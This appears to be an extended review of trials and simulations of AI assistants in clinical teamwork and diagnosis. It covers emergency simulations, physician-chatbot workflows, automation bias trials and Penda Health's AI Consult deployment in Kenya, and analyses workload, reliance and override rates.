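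Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, point out that the established teamwork scales were designed for human-only teams. Those scales do not measure how well a team gets information from an AI system or whether it overrides the system for good reasons. Even on a validated scale, a team that quietly read a wrong answer and rejected it might get a low score for communication and no credit for its judgement.

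A newer or larger model would probably make fewer mistakes in Finnish, and training might help students ask better questions, but they would still have to read the answers. The trial had no dashboard group, so it cannot show whether conversing with the model drew students away from each other or whether any screen would have done the same.

### Experts and a chatbot in a diabetic emergency

The Finnish trial did not measure workload. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) report that a chatbot increased workload for specialists treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The team has to give fluids, insulin and potassium and keep adjusting them as new blood results arrive.

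Twelve paediatric diabetes specialists, with an average of ten years' experience, each led a team through the same case. Throughout, they could consult a GPT-4 chatbot that had the latest guidelines and could do calculations. All 12 belonged to the working group on Italy's guidelines for this emergency, so they were unlikely to need much help with them.

Afterwards they completed the User Experience Questionnaire, which gives scores from −3 to +3 and treats anything below −0.8 as a negative evaluation:

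| Quality | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +1.4 | +0.8 to +2.0 |
| Attractiveness | −0.9 | −1.3 to −0.5 |
| Clarity | −1.05 | −1.5 to −0.6 |
| Dependability | −1.1 | −1.5 to −0.7 |
| Efficiency | −1.2 | −1.6 to −0.8 |

The Italian specialists disliked using their chatbot, whereas many of the students and junior doctors in the Yale simulations found GutGPT easy to use. The specialists had more experience and used a different chatbot, and either could explain the contrast.

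The claim of cognitive overload rests on observation of the teams and on interviews in which each specialist answered a standard set of questions, including one on perceived cognitive load. The specialists said the chatbot's recommendations were long and not specific enough to the child, and that they had to pick out and check the useful parts at the busiest moments. This account of extra work is believable, but the researchers did not use a workload scale, and no team managed the case without the chatbot. The study therefore shows that specialists found the chatbot burdensome, but not how much it added to the workload of an already demanding case.

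Monzani and colleagues also aimed to assess objective performance, but they report no figures for treatment errors, delays or adherence to the guidelines. They conclude that AI is not ready to lead the treatment of ketoacidosis. That may well be true, but their simulation did not test it, because a human specialist led every team and the chatbot only advised.

The researchers explain the failure as a paradox of expertise. The chatbot needed precise, up-to-date measurements, and a team skilled enough to collect and enter them could probably manage the case without it. The chatbot also could not take in things the specialists noticed at the bedside, such as a subtle change in the child's breathing.

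This argument is convincing for national experts. It is weaker for a doctor in a small hospital who can read a blood result but rarely treats ketoacidosis and is unsure how much insulin to give. Some of the extra work may also have come from entering data, which software can avoid by reading results from the patient's record.

### Speaking and listening

A voice system would let clinicians keep their eyes on the patient. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) tested one with 25 people who had no first-aid training. Each found a mannequin bleeding heavily from the shoulder and spoke to an early version of ChatGPT, which played an emergency call handler. The researchers told it to keep every reply under 30 words and always ask one follow-up question.

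ChatGPT directed the conversation, giving a command in 74% of its turns and asking a question in 62%. Participants mostly answered its questions. They never gave it a command and asked a question in only 11% of their turns. The instructions to ChatGPT encouraged this pattern, but participants could still ask for more detail.

Only five of the 25 participants controlled the bleeding properly. In ChatGPT's instructions, nearly all participants were told to press on the wound, but only 72% were told to keep pressing. About half were told to move the victim's body, which can do harm in some cases. Average trust, on a scale from 5 to 25, was similar among those who succeeded (18.0) and those who failed (18.6). Short spoken instructions were easy to accept, and untrained people had little basis for noticing omissions.

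Participants rated their workload at 58.1 out of 100 on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Nobody did the task with a human call handler or a printed card, so the figure does not show whether ChatGPT made it easier or harder. Each participant also worked alone. In a resuscitation room, a spoken reply would leave people's eyes free but compete with their colleagues' voices.

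An assistant that mostly listens could avoid this. Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026) built one for the handover of patients from surgery to intensive care, described in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*. It displayed a checklist and a live transcript while the clinicians spoke, then used Google's Gemini to write a structured note and list anything they had left out. Ten pairs of medical students and first-year residents did one simulated handover with the assistant and one with a paper checklist, in random order.

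Workload was similar, averaging 15.8 with the assistant and 12.9 with the paper checklist (P = .50). The checklist scored somewhat higher on the System Usability Scale, 81.4 against 74.3 (P = .06). With 20 participants, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so the assistant may still have been slightly harder to use.

Knowing that the AI was recording them did seem to change how people spoke. One trainee said, "We were more formal because we knew the AI was picking up everything." Formality may help in a handover, where people need to state doses and plans clearly. But before the simulations, one educator had worried that recording would make trainees avoid asking questions that might sound stupid. The study did not count questions, and a planned handover is much calmer than an emergency.

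### Prompts that nobody has to request

Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, found that teams worked together better when they used the system, which has no chatbot. They studied 18 teams treating a simulated child in cardiac arrest. Each team had a leader, a nurse who prepared medicines, a nurse who kept the record and three actors in supporting roles.

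Nine teams used the new system. As the recording nurse entered each event on a tablet, the software worked out the next step in the resuscitation guideline. A 65-inch screen showed the whole team the current tasks, timers and treatments already given. The leader and the medication nurse also wore headsets that displayed prompts for their own roles in their field of view. In the other nine teams, the leader had a standard pocket card and the recording nurse wrote on paper.

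Leaders who used the system rated their workload at 47.2 out of 100, compared with 62.2 for those with the pocket card (P = .022). Workload also fell for the recording nurses but did not clearly change for the medication nurses, who had to press buttons in their headset display. Teamwork scores averaged 39.2 out of 54 with the system and 35.8 without it (P = .030), but leadership scores were almost identical.

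This is better evidence on teamwork than the Finnish ratings because two trained raters scored every video on a validated scale and agreed closely. However, the raters could see which teams had the equipment. The teams with the system had practised on a short walk-through case, while the others spent the same time reviewing the pocket card and discussing their approach. By chance, four leaders in the group with the system taught paediatric resuscitation, compared with one in the other group.

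The leader did not have to type anything or think of a question, and everybody could see the same screen. Those features could protect discussion, but Cheng and colleagues tested the whole system at once, so they cannot tell which part helped. The Finnish teams also had a different comparison group, so the two trials do not show that a shared display is better than a chatbot. A display also does not necessarily improve decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of care for severely injured children, AI summaries of the available information did not significantly improve clinicians' decisions, but did not slow them down.

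A language model can also prompt a team without being asked. The best evidence that this can help comes from outside medicine. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 online groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, everyone saw the same four facts, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool these facts to find the right one. A medical team has a similar problem when the nurse knows about an allergy and the doctor choosing the drug does not.

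In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the text chat. After each new message, it scored how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It sent the highest-scoring one only if the score was above 70 out of 100. It did not have the facts about the candidates, so it could not give the group the answer. Some groups received these messages together, and in others each member received them privately.

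Without the language model, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) both when the messages were shared and when they were private. The groups exchanged about the same number of messages in all three conditions, so the language model did not reduce discussion, whereas ChatGPT seems to have done so in Finland.

It is less clear that the groups reasoned better. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the language model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a lone dissenter. Sharing may also have improved. Groups that received shared messages mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the language model. Groups that received private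 messages averaged 1.9, which was not significantly higher than in groups without the model.

These groups could read the language model's messages with little disruption because they were already communicating by text and had no patient to watch. A clinical version might put a single line on a shared screen, such as a reminder that nobody has mentioned allergies. A trial would need to check whether the team then discussed allergies or just stopped to read the screen.

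## Physicians consulting a chatbot alone

Physicians often consult a chatbot on their own. Several trials have studied this with written cases instead of a patient or a mannequin. They compared a chatbot with conventional resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, or compared two ways of working with a chatbot. None included a dashboard, so they cannot show whether a chatbot works better than one. But they graded physicians' answers against an expert standard, which the Yale simulations did not do for treatment decisions.

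### Access to GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, give the adjusted difference as 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Yet GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, 18 points higher than physicians without it.

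In a second trial by the same group, 92 physicians worked through five cases about managing a patient's care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), and they spent about 119 seconds longer on each case. Barone and colleagues point out that the extra time could have gone into useful thought or into checking the chatbot.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still relevant to ask why such a capable model helped physicians so little in the diagnosis trial. A later analysis of the chat logs found that no approach to prompting was associated with higher scores, whether physicians pasted in the whole case, copied parts of it, summarised it or typed short searches. This is some evidence against the suggestion that physicians did not know how to write prompts, although with so few physicians the analysis could have missed a modest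 benefit. Part of the problem may have been what physicians did with the answers.

### A system that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to solve this problem by changing how physicians worked with GPT-4. They did not retrain the model. They wrote a long set of instructions that made it follow a fixed procedure:

1. The physician and the model each assess the case, listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.
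2. The model combines the two assessments in a table. For each diagnosis, the table shows whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique.
3. The physician can question the model about any of this before submitting a final answer.

Suppose a patient is short of breath, and the physician suspects heart failure or pneumonia while the model suggests heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. The table would list heart failure as a diagnosis both suggested. It might note that the patient has no fever, which counts against pneumonia, and has a swollen calf, which supports a clot. The physician gets a response to their own reasoning as well as the model's list.

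Seventy American physicians took part, 39 of them residents and 31 attendings, and nearly all worked in internal medicine. In online sessions of up to five people, each physician worked alone and completed as many of six cases as they could in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of two workflows. In the AI-first workflow, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its analysis before writing their own answers. In the AI-second workflow, 43 physicians answered with conventional resources, then pasted in the case with their answers and decided whether to revise them.

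| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both workflows scored significantly higher than conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

The 75% was the AI-second physicians' own score on their first answers, before they saw the AI's. Their gain of 6.8 points therefore includes any benefit from looking at the case again. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how large that benefit was. The AI-first gain of 9.9 points avoids this problem because it comes from comparing different physicians.

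Lists of evidence, which a language model can easily produce, counted heavily in the grading. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for naming three plausible diagnoses and giving evidence for and against them. The other four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. Scores for these decisions improved too, rising by 14.9 percentage points in the AI-second group.

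That average includes some losses. The actionable score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the analysis.) The gains totalled 102 points and the losses 13, so the AI did far more good than harm by this measure. But when the score changed, it fell about one time in five. A lost point might be a harmless omission or a missed test that the patient urgently needed, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

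Almost all participants liked the system, and about 97% agreed that its recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been well disposed toward it. Their confidence is also a poor guide to when the advice made an answer worse.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to tailoring the model for collaboration. They used the same cases and grading as the earlier diagnosis trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 had made little difference, and the model alone did about equally well in both. Their explanation is plausible, but only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so greater familiarity could also have contributed. Including a group that used ordinary ChatGPT would have shown whether the tailoring made the difference.

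The AI's written response may have mattered more than the free conversation. In the AI-second group, 14 of 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the case and their answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading the response, which was a written critique, usually with a table. A dashboard could display both if it also let physicians enter their own assessment.

### Who answers first

The order of the physician's and the AI's opinions matters because of anchoring, the tendency of an early judgment to bias later ones toward it. A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis first may have trouble thinking of another.

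Overall scores were 3 points higher when the AI went first, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6, so the trial did not establish a difference. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (P = .026), but this was one of several secondary results and needs replication.

Average time per case was also similar, at 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with it second. The difference became statistically significant after the researchers removed six physicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the AI-second group, so removing them may have made the two groups less comparable.

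Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's opinion was more persuasive when it came first, as an earlier study of radiologists had found. Their trial could not confirm this because the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did not record their own judgment beforehand. High scores do not rule out anchoring, because being drawn toward the AI's answer raises scores whenever the AI is right.

There is better evidence that the physician's opinion anchored the AI. The researchers took 29 cases from each workflow, matched so that both sets covered the same two patients, and checked how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. When the AI had seen the physician's answers, this happened in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list contained all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the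 figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers planned this analysis only after noticing a pattern in the transcripts, and it covered only two patients, but the difference in diagnoses is much too large to dismiss as chance.

The instructions required the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. But the physician pasted both into the same message, and a language model's output can depend on anything in the text it receives. Software could enforce the separation by sending the case alone, saving the model's analysis and then adding the physician's answers. This would take one extra request to the model.

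These physicians could mistake their own ideas for a second opinion, as could the Yale team that told GutGPT its plan and asked "do you agree?" When the chatbot copies a physician's ideas, its answer also has less room for new ones, which might partly explain why the AI-second group did worse on actionable decisions.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in a meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with various kinds of AI, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Neither of Everett and colleagues' workflows was a pure handover, so this finding does not show which is better. One practical advantage of the AI-second workflow is that it records the physician's opinion before the AI can influence it.

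### Deliberate errors in the advice

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI described a patient as having a fever when the temperature was only 99.6 °F. A physician objected, and the AI accepted the correction. To measure how well physicians in general resist bad advice, researchers need to know which advice is bad, and the simplest way is to insert errors deliberately.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, in which physicians consulted a chatbot alone. The trial tested whether physicians with AI training are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, when they are free not to use the system. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The planned training covered what language models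 can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025).

Each physician worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned one group to error-free suggestions and the other to suggestions that included deliberate errors. Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the errors were in three of the six cases. The trial listing, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The cases came in random order so that nobody could detect a pattern, and reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

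Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that those who received the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores, even though they had studied the weaknesses of language models.

The average difference between the groups understates the effect of seeing a flawed suggestion. Half the cases in the flawed group had sound advice, and about 30% of the physicians did not consult the chatbot. If the others consulted it for every case, the group saw flawed suggestions in only 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of its cases. A 10-point difference in the average score would then mean a difference of about 29 points in the cases where a physician saw one.

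However, not all of that difference would be harm, because the comparison group's correct advice could have raised its score. Suppose physicians would score 60% on a case without AI, 85% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. The trial would find a gap of 40 points between the groups, but the wrong advice would have lowered the score by only 15. Separating the harm from the missed benefit requires a group without AI, or a record of each physician's answer before the advice arrived.

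Patel concludes that the solution is better system design, not better education. Physicians in the trial still made mistakes after taking the course, but every participant had taken it, so its effect on the number of mistakes is unknown. The trial also did not compare different designs. A system that asks for the physician's diagnosis first might help, but it would need its own trial.

The result fits the loan study, in which members of the public using a GPT-4 chatbot abandoned most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The physicians had far more relevant knowledge but still did worse with flawed advice. However, a trial that puts errors in half the cases cannot show how often physicians would be misled in practice, because that also depends on how often the system is wrong.

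### The growing cost of rejecting good advice

Current systems can be right much more often than an unassisted physician, at least on hard cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* about MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. An earlier version of that work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the system and its test worked.

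In MAI-DxO, one language model plays the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best separate them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading candidate. A fourth tracks cost, and the fifth checks for mistakes. After they debate, the system asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI being tested began with a summary of two or three sentences and had to ask for everything else. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, held the full case file and revealed a finding only in response to a specific request. When a requested test was not in the original article, the Gatekeeper invented a result consistent with the case, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed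 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Another language model graded the final diagnosis and counted it as correct if any remaining error would leave the patient's care largely unchanged.

This is harder and more realistic than reading a complete case, since choosing the next question is part of diagnosis. In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a second set of cases, more typical of an emergency department, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

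Nobody in this study received MAI-DxO's advice, so it did not measure reliance. But the scores can show what is at stake when a physician and such a system disagree. If their mistakes were unrelated, 100 cases of each kind would divide roughly as follows:

| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| Only the AI right | 53 | 42 |
| Only the physician right | 6 | 9 |
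| Both wrong | 11 | 11 |

On the complex cases, a physician who rejected all the advice would lose 53 correct diagnoses that only the AI had made, while one who accepted all of it would lose six that only the physician had made. In reality, some cases are probably hard for both, which would lower both figures. Their difference has to stay at 47, the gap between the two scores, so the smaller figure would fall by a larger proportion and the ratio between them would grow.

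Suppose physicians cannot tell which disputed answers are right. Each additional 10% of cases in which they keep their own answer then lowers accuracy by 10% of the gap between the AI's accuracy and theirs. That is a loss of 4.7 correct diagnoses per 100 complex cases and 3.3 per 100 emergency cases. The loss from under-reliance would be zero if the AI were only as accurate as the physicians, and it grows as the AI improves, even if physicians' behaviour stays the same.

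These figures probably overstate the gap in ordinary practice, because the journal chooses cases for their difficulty and the physicians were generalists working alone, without the specialists they could call in a hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a smaller gap on emergency cases, where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right 67% of the time and physicians 55%. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

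*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI in the study, which was not a chatbot, outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of how well readings separate diseased from healthy patients. Yet the radiologists did no better on average with its help, because they gave its output too little weight.

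The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, while its uncertain predictions made readings worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's prediction only when they are unsure. This would be difficult to do with a chatbot. Barone and colleagues describe an evaluation of four families of language models in which the models' stated confidence tended to be too high. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed worked better in some analyses, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

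### What an override rate can show

Hospitals can easily count how often physicians reject advice (the override rate), but they seldom know straight away whether the advice was right. As with the invented day and night doctors, hospitals cannot tell from this rate alone whether physicians rejected the recommendations that were wrong, so a high rate is not reliable evidence of distrust, nor a low one of complacency.

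The rate also depends on the quality of the advice. Suppose physicians reject 10% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, and the hospital then replaces its system with a more accurate one. For 200 recommendations from each, the numbers would be:

| | Old system, 80% correct | New system, 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 16 of 160 | 19 of 190 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
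| Override rate | 40 of 200 = 20% | 25 of 200 = 12.5% |
| Share of overrides that were mistakes | 16 of 40 = 40% | 19 of 25 = 76% |

With the new system, the override rate falls by more than a third, although the physicians are exactly as critical as before. About three-quarters of their overrides are now mistakes, whereas most were justified with the old system. A hospital that saw only the falling rate might worry that its staff had stopped checking the advice, but their rejection of good advice would be the larger problem.

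An override rate is more useful if the hospital knows roughly how often the advice is wrong. If 20% of recommendations are wrong and physicians override only 5%, they have caught at most a quarter of the errors, so the over-reliance rate is at least 75%. If they override 50%, they have rejected at least 30 of every 80 correct recommendations, an under-reliance rate of at least 37.5%. But if they override 20%, the same as the error rate, they may have rejected every wrong recommendation or none of them.

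Overrides are hard to count when physicians consult a chatbot. The Pakistani physicians who never consulted GPT-4o neither overrode its advice nor relied on it. In the AI-second workflow, the AI often repeated the physician's own diagnoses, which left less to reject, so a low override rate there could reflect the AI's copying rather than the physician's trust. When the score for a case did not change, the physician may have rejected the advice, or the AI may have agreed with the physician from the start.

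Barone and colleagues propose focusing on harmful changes to decisions, time spent checking, and outcomes that matter to patients. To identify a harmful change, a hospital needs the physician's first answer, the advice, the final decision and a later judgment of which was right. It could collect these for a random sample of cases, including some in which the physician accepted the advice, because a review limited to overrides would miss wrong advice that physicians followed.

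## Language-model advice inside clinical software: AICare and Penda Health

The physicians in those trials had to open a chatbot and give it a case. Other systems put a language model's advice inside software that clinicians already have open, so they don't have to write questions. In AICare, a Chinese system for kidney disease and pregnancy, the advice is one panel of a dashboard. In AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its Kenyan clinics, a language model checks the patient's record in the background and warns the clinician about possible mistakes.

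### A dashboard with a written recommendation

AICare makes two kinds of prediction. For patients on long-term dialysis, it estimates the risk of dying within a year, and for women carrying more than one baby, the risk of giving birth before 37 weeks. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, describe three panels on the patient's page:

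- A curve shows how the predicted risk has changed from one visit to the next.
- A list ranks the patient's test results and other characteristics by their importance to the latest prediction. Clicking on one adds its history to the curve.
- A written recommendation names the main risk factors, summarises the trend and suggests what to investigate.

A separate view compares the patient's results with those of other patients.

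Suppose a dialysis patient's predicted risk has climbed from 20% to 45% over six visits. The list might put albumin, a protein in the blood, at the top. The doctor clicks on it and sees that albumin fell as the risk rose. The text beside the chart describes the same pattern and suggests checking the patient's nutrition.

A predictive model calculates the risks and the importance scores. The software then sends the model's main findings to DeepSeek, a language model, and instructs it to base its advice strictly on them. The advice therefore largely restates the other panels, and its agreement with the curve is not a second opinion. The paper describes no chat box, so doctors can question the advice only by exploring the charts. Otherwise, AICare is close to the combined tool that participants in the Tartu study wanted.

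### Sixteen clinicians and ten past patients

Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with three obstetricians and 13 people from nephrology (kidney medicine), including doctors, nurses and medical students. Each participant judged ten real past patients, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same record that had no predictions or interactive charts. Nine participants started with AICare and seven started with the summary.

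| Measure | Participants | Static record | AICare | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 12 | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | .77 |
| Correct risk judgements | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | .62 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | .023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 |

Participants found the work easier with AICare and felt surer of their answers, but the study cannot show that their answers were better. The accuracy figures come from eight people at one hospital, who got 29 of 40 judgements right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. The scoring was also crude, because a judgement counted as correct if the participant put the risk of death above 50% for a patient who died or below 50% for one who survived. An accurate estimate of 40% would therefore be marked wrong if the patient died.

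Greater confidence is good only if people are more confident when they are right. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included patients for whom the model's prediction was wrong, but they did not report results for these cases separately, so the study provides no over-reliance rate.

The paper reports that the model's accuracy on the hospital's ten cases was 80%, but this figure may belong to a different set. The paper also gives a sensitivity of 66.7%, which is impossible if five of the ten patients died, as it reports for this hospital. That sensitivity would fit the ten cases from the other nephrology department, where three died.

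AICare averaged 63.9 on the System Usability Scale, below the usual benchmark of 68. Staff at a regional hospital gave it 72.2, while those in the two departments of a leading national hospital gave it 56 and 55. Several people found the risk curve messy or overwhelming after adding multiple test results to it. Nobody rated the static record on this scale, so AICare may still have been the easier of the two to use.

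Average trust in AICare was 5.2 out of 7, and the interviews suggest trust depended on whether AICare's reasons made medical sense. One doctor, who usually looked at albumin and potassium, said the model's emphasis on sodium and a hormone "opened up my thinking". Another distrusted the system because it highly ranked a kidney marker that she thought was unimportant in that context.

The curve got the highest average usefulness rating, 82.8 out of 100, followed by the list of risk factors (81.3), the written recommendation (78.1) and the comparison with other patients (76.6). With 16 raters who often disagreed, these gaps are too small to establish a ranking. Disagreement about the written recommendation was clearest in the interviews, where an obstetrician called it a "quick consult note" and a senior kidney specialist called it "boilerplate".

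The text also contained at least one mistake. It listed digestive disease as a risk factor when the recorded value was zero, and the doctor who described this said it destroyed trust. Such mistakes are easier to catch on a combined screen than in a chat window, because the recorded value is beside the text and the doctor doesn't have to look it up.

### Did experience change how people used AICare?

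Senior clinicians took longer with AICare than without it (132 seconds against 114), while junior clinicians were faster (75 seconds against 111). Seniors also made more correct judgements with AICare (20 of 25 against 14 of 25), while juniors made fewer (9 of 15 against 11 of 15). None of these differences was statistically significant.

Screen recordings did show a significant difference in behaviour between seniors and juniors. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve more often, moved more between past and current results, and looked further down the list of risk factors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors were testing the AI's logic, while juniors used the AI as a framework for their own analysis. They warn that juniors might come to accept its output passively.

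That worry is reasonable, and the Yale students' deference to GutGPT is consistent with it. But the recordings cover only three juniors, and a person may hover over a cluttered chart because it is hard to read. It is also unclear who the juniors were. The paper defines them as people with five years' experience or less and counts seven, but its participant list contains only five. One person at the hospital that supplied the accuracy results meets the definition, yet those results include three juniors.

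The bigger limitation is that participants had a prediction, interactive charts and written advice together, or had none of them. The lower workload may have come entirely from seeing test results plotted as a line instead of listed in a table, which requires no AI. To find out what the language model contributed, researchers would need to compare AICare with the same dashboard without the text.

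### Penda's first version had a button

AICare's participants assessed the cases of past patients in a quiet office. Penda tested its system during ordinary visits, so its results are much better evidence about routine care, though they provide little evidence about which interface is best.

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients of all ages after three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024, Penda gave its clinicians the first version of AI Consult. A clinician pressed a button in the electronic record and chose a type of advice, such as a short summary or a management plan. A GPT-4 model wrote the advice from that visit's notes.

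*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians chose the short summary in 61% of their requests and the most detailed reply in only 15%. They gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the replies they rated. But they often did not ask for advice when they thought a case was familiar.

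In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the system's most detailed reply. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response.

The reviewers thought 115 replies (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. By the paper's calculation, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, so they seem to have preferred bad advice to good.

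Part of the gap has a less alarming explanation. The researchers later audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Following such advice requires no change to the plan, while following good advice means revising it. Some of these errors would have happened without the AI, as with the dermatologists who were already wrong before they saw incorrect AI advice. The low uptake of good advice is harder to dismiss. In 362 visits, clinicians continued with a risky plan although the model had offered helpful guidance.

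### A visit with background warnings

Penda rebuilt the tool so that it no longer waited for a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how the second version works:

1. The clinician types the patient's symptoms, measurements and history, then moves to another part of the record.
2. This triggers the software to send everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The instructions include a summary of relevant guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of minor and serious problems.
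3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
4. The clinician changes the record or leaves it as it is. After a change, the software checks again.

The same check follows when the clinician orders tests, enters a diagnosis or prescribes medicines.

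Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which the background check worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought an infant just had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. She would have had no reason to ask a chatbot about his heart. However, one case cannot show how often a background check makes such a difference.

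Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. The first design also had no green tick to show that there was no warning, so clinicians waited in case one was coming. Penda chose GPT-4o over a slower reasoning model because late advice was of little use.

### Fewer errors in the notes

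Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda introduced the new version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. Among the clinicians who stayed long enough to take part, the 57 with AI Consult handled 20,589 visits and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (These add up to 39,579, although the paper's abstract gives 39,849.) AI Consult ran invisibly for the comparison group, so the researchers could count the warnings those clinicians would have received.

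The study therefore compared receiving AI Consult's advice with not receiving it. It did not test AI Consult against a dashboard, a chatbot or the same warnings in another form.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group they came from. From March, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool, the results were as follows:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
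|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

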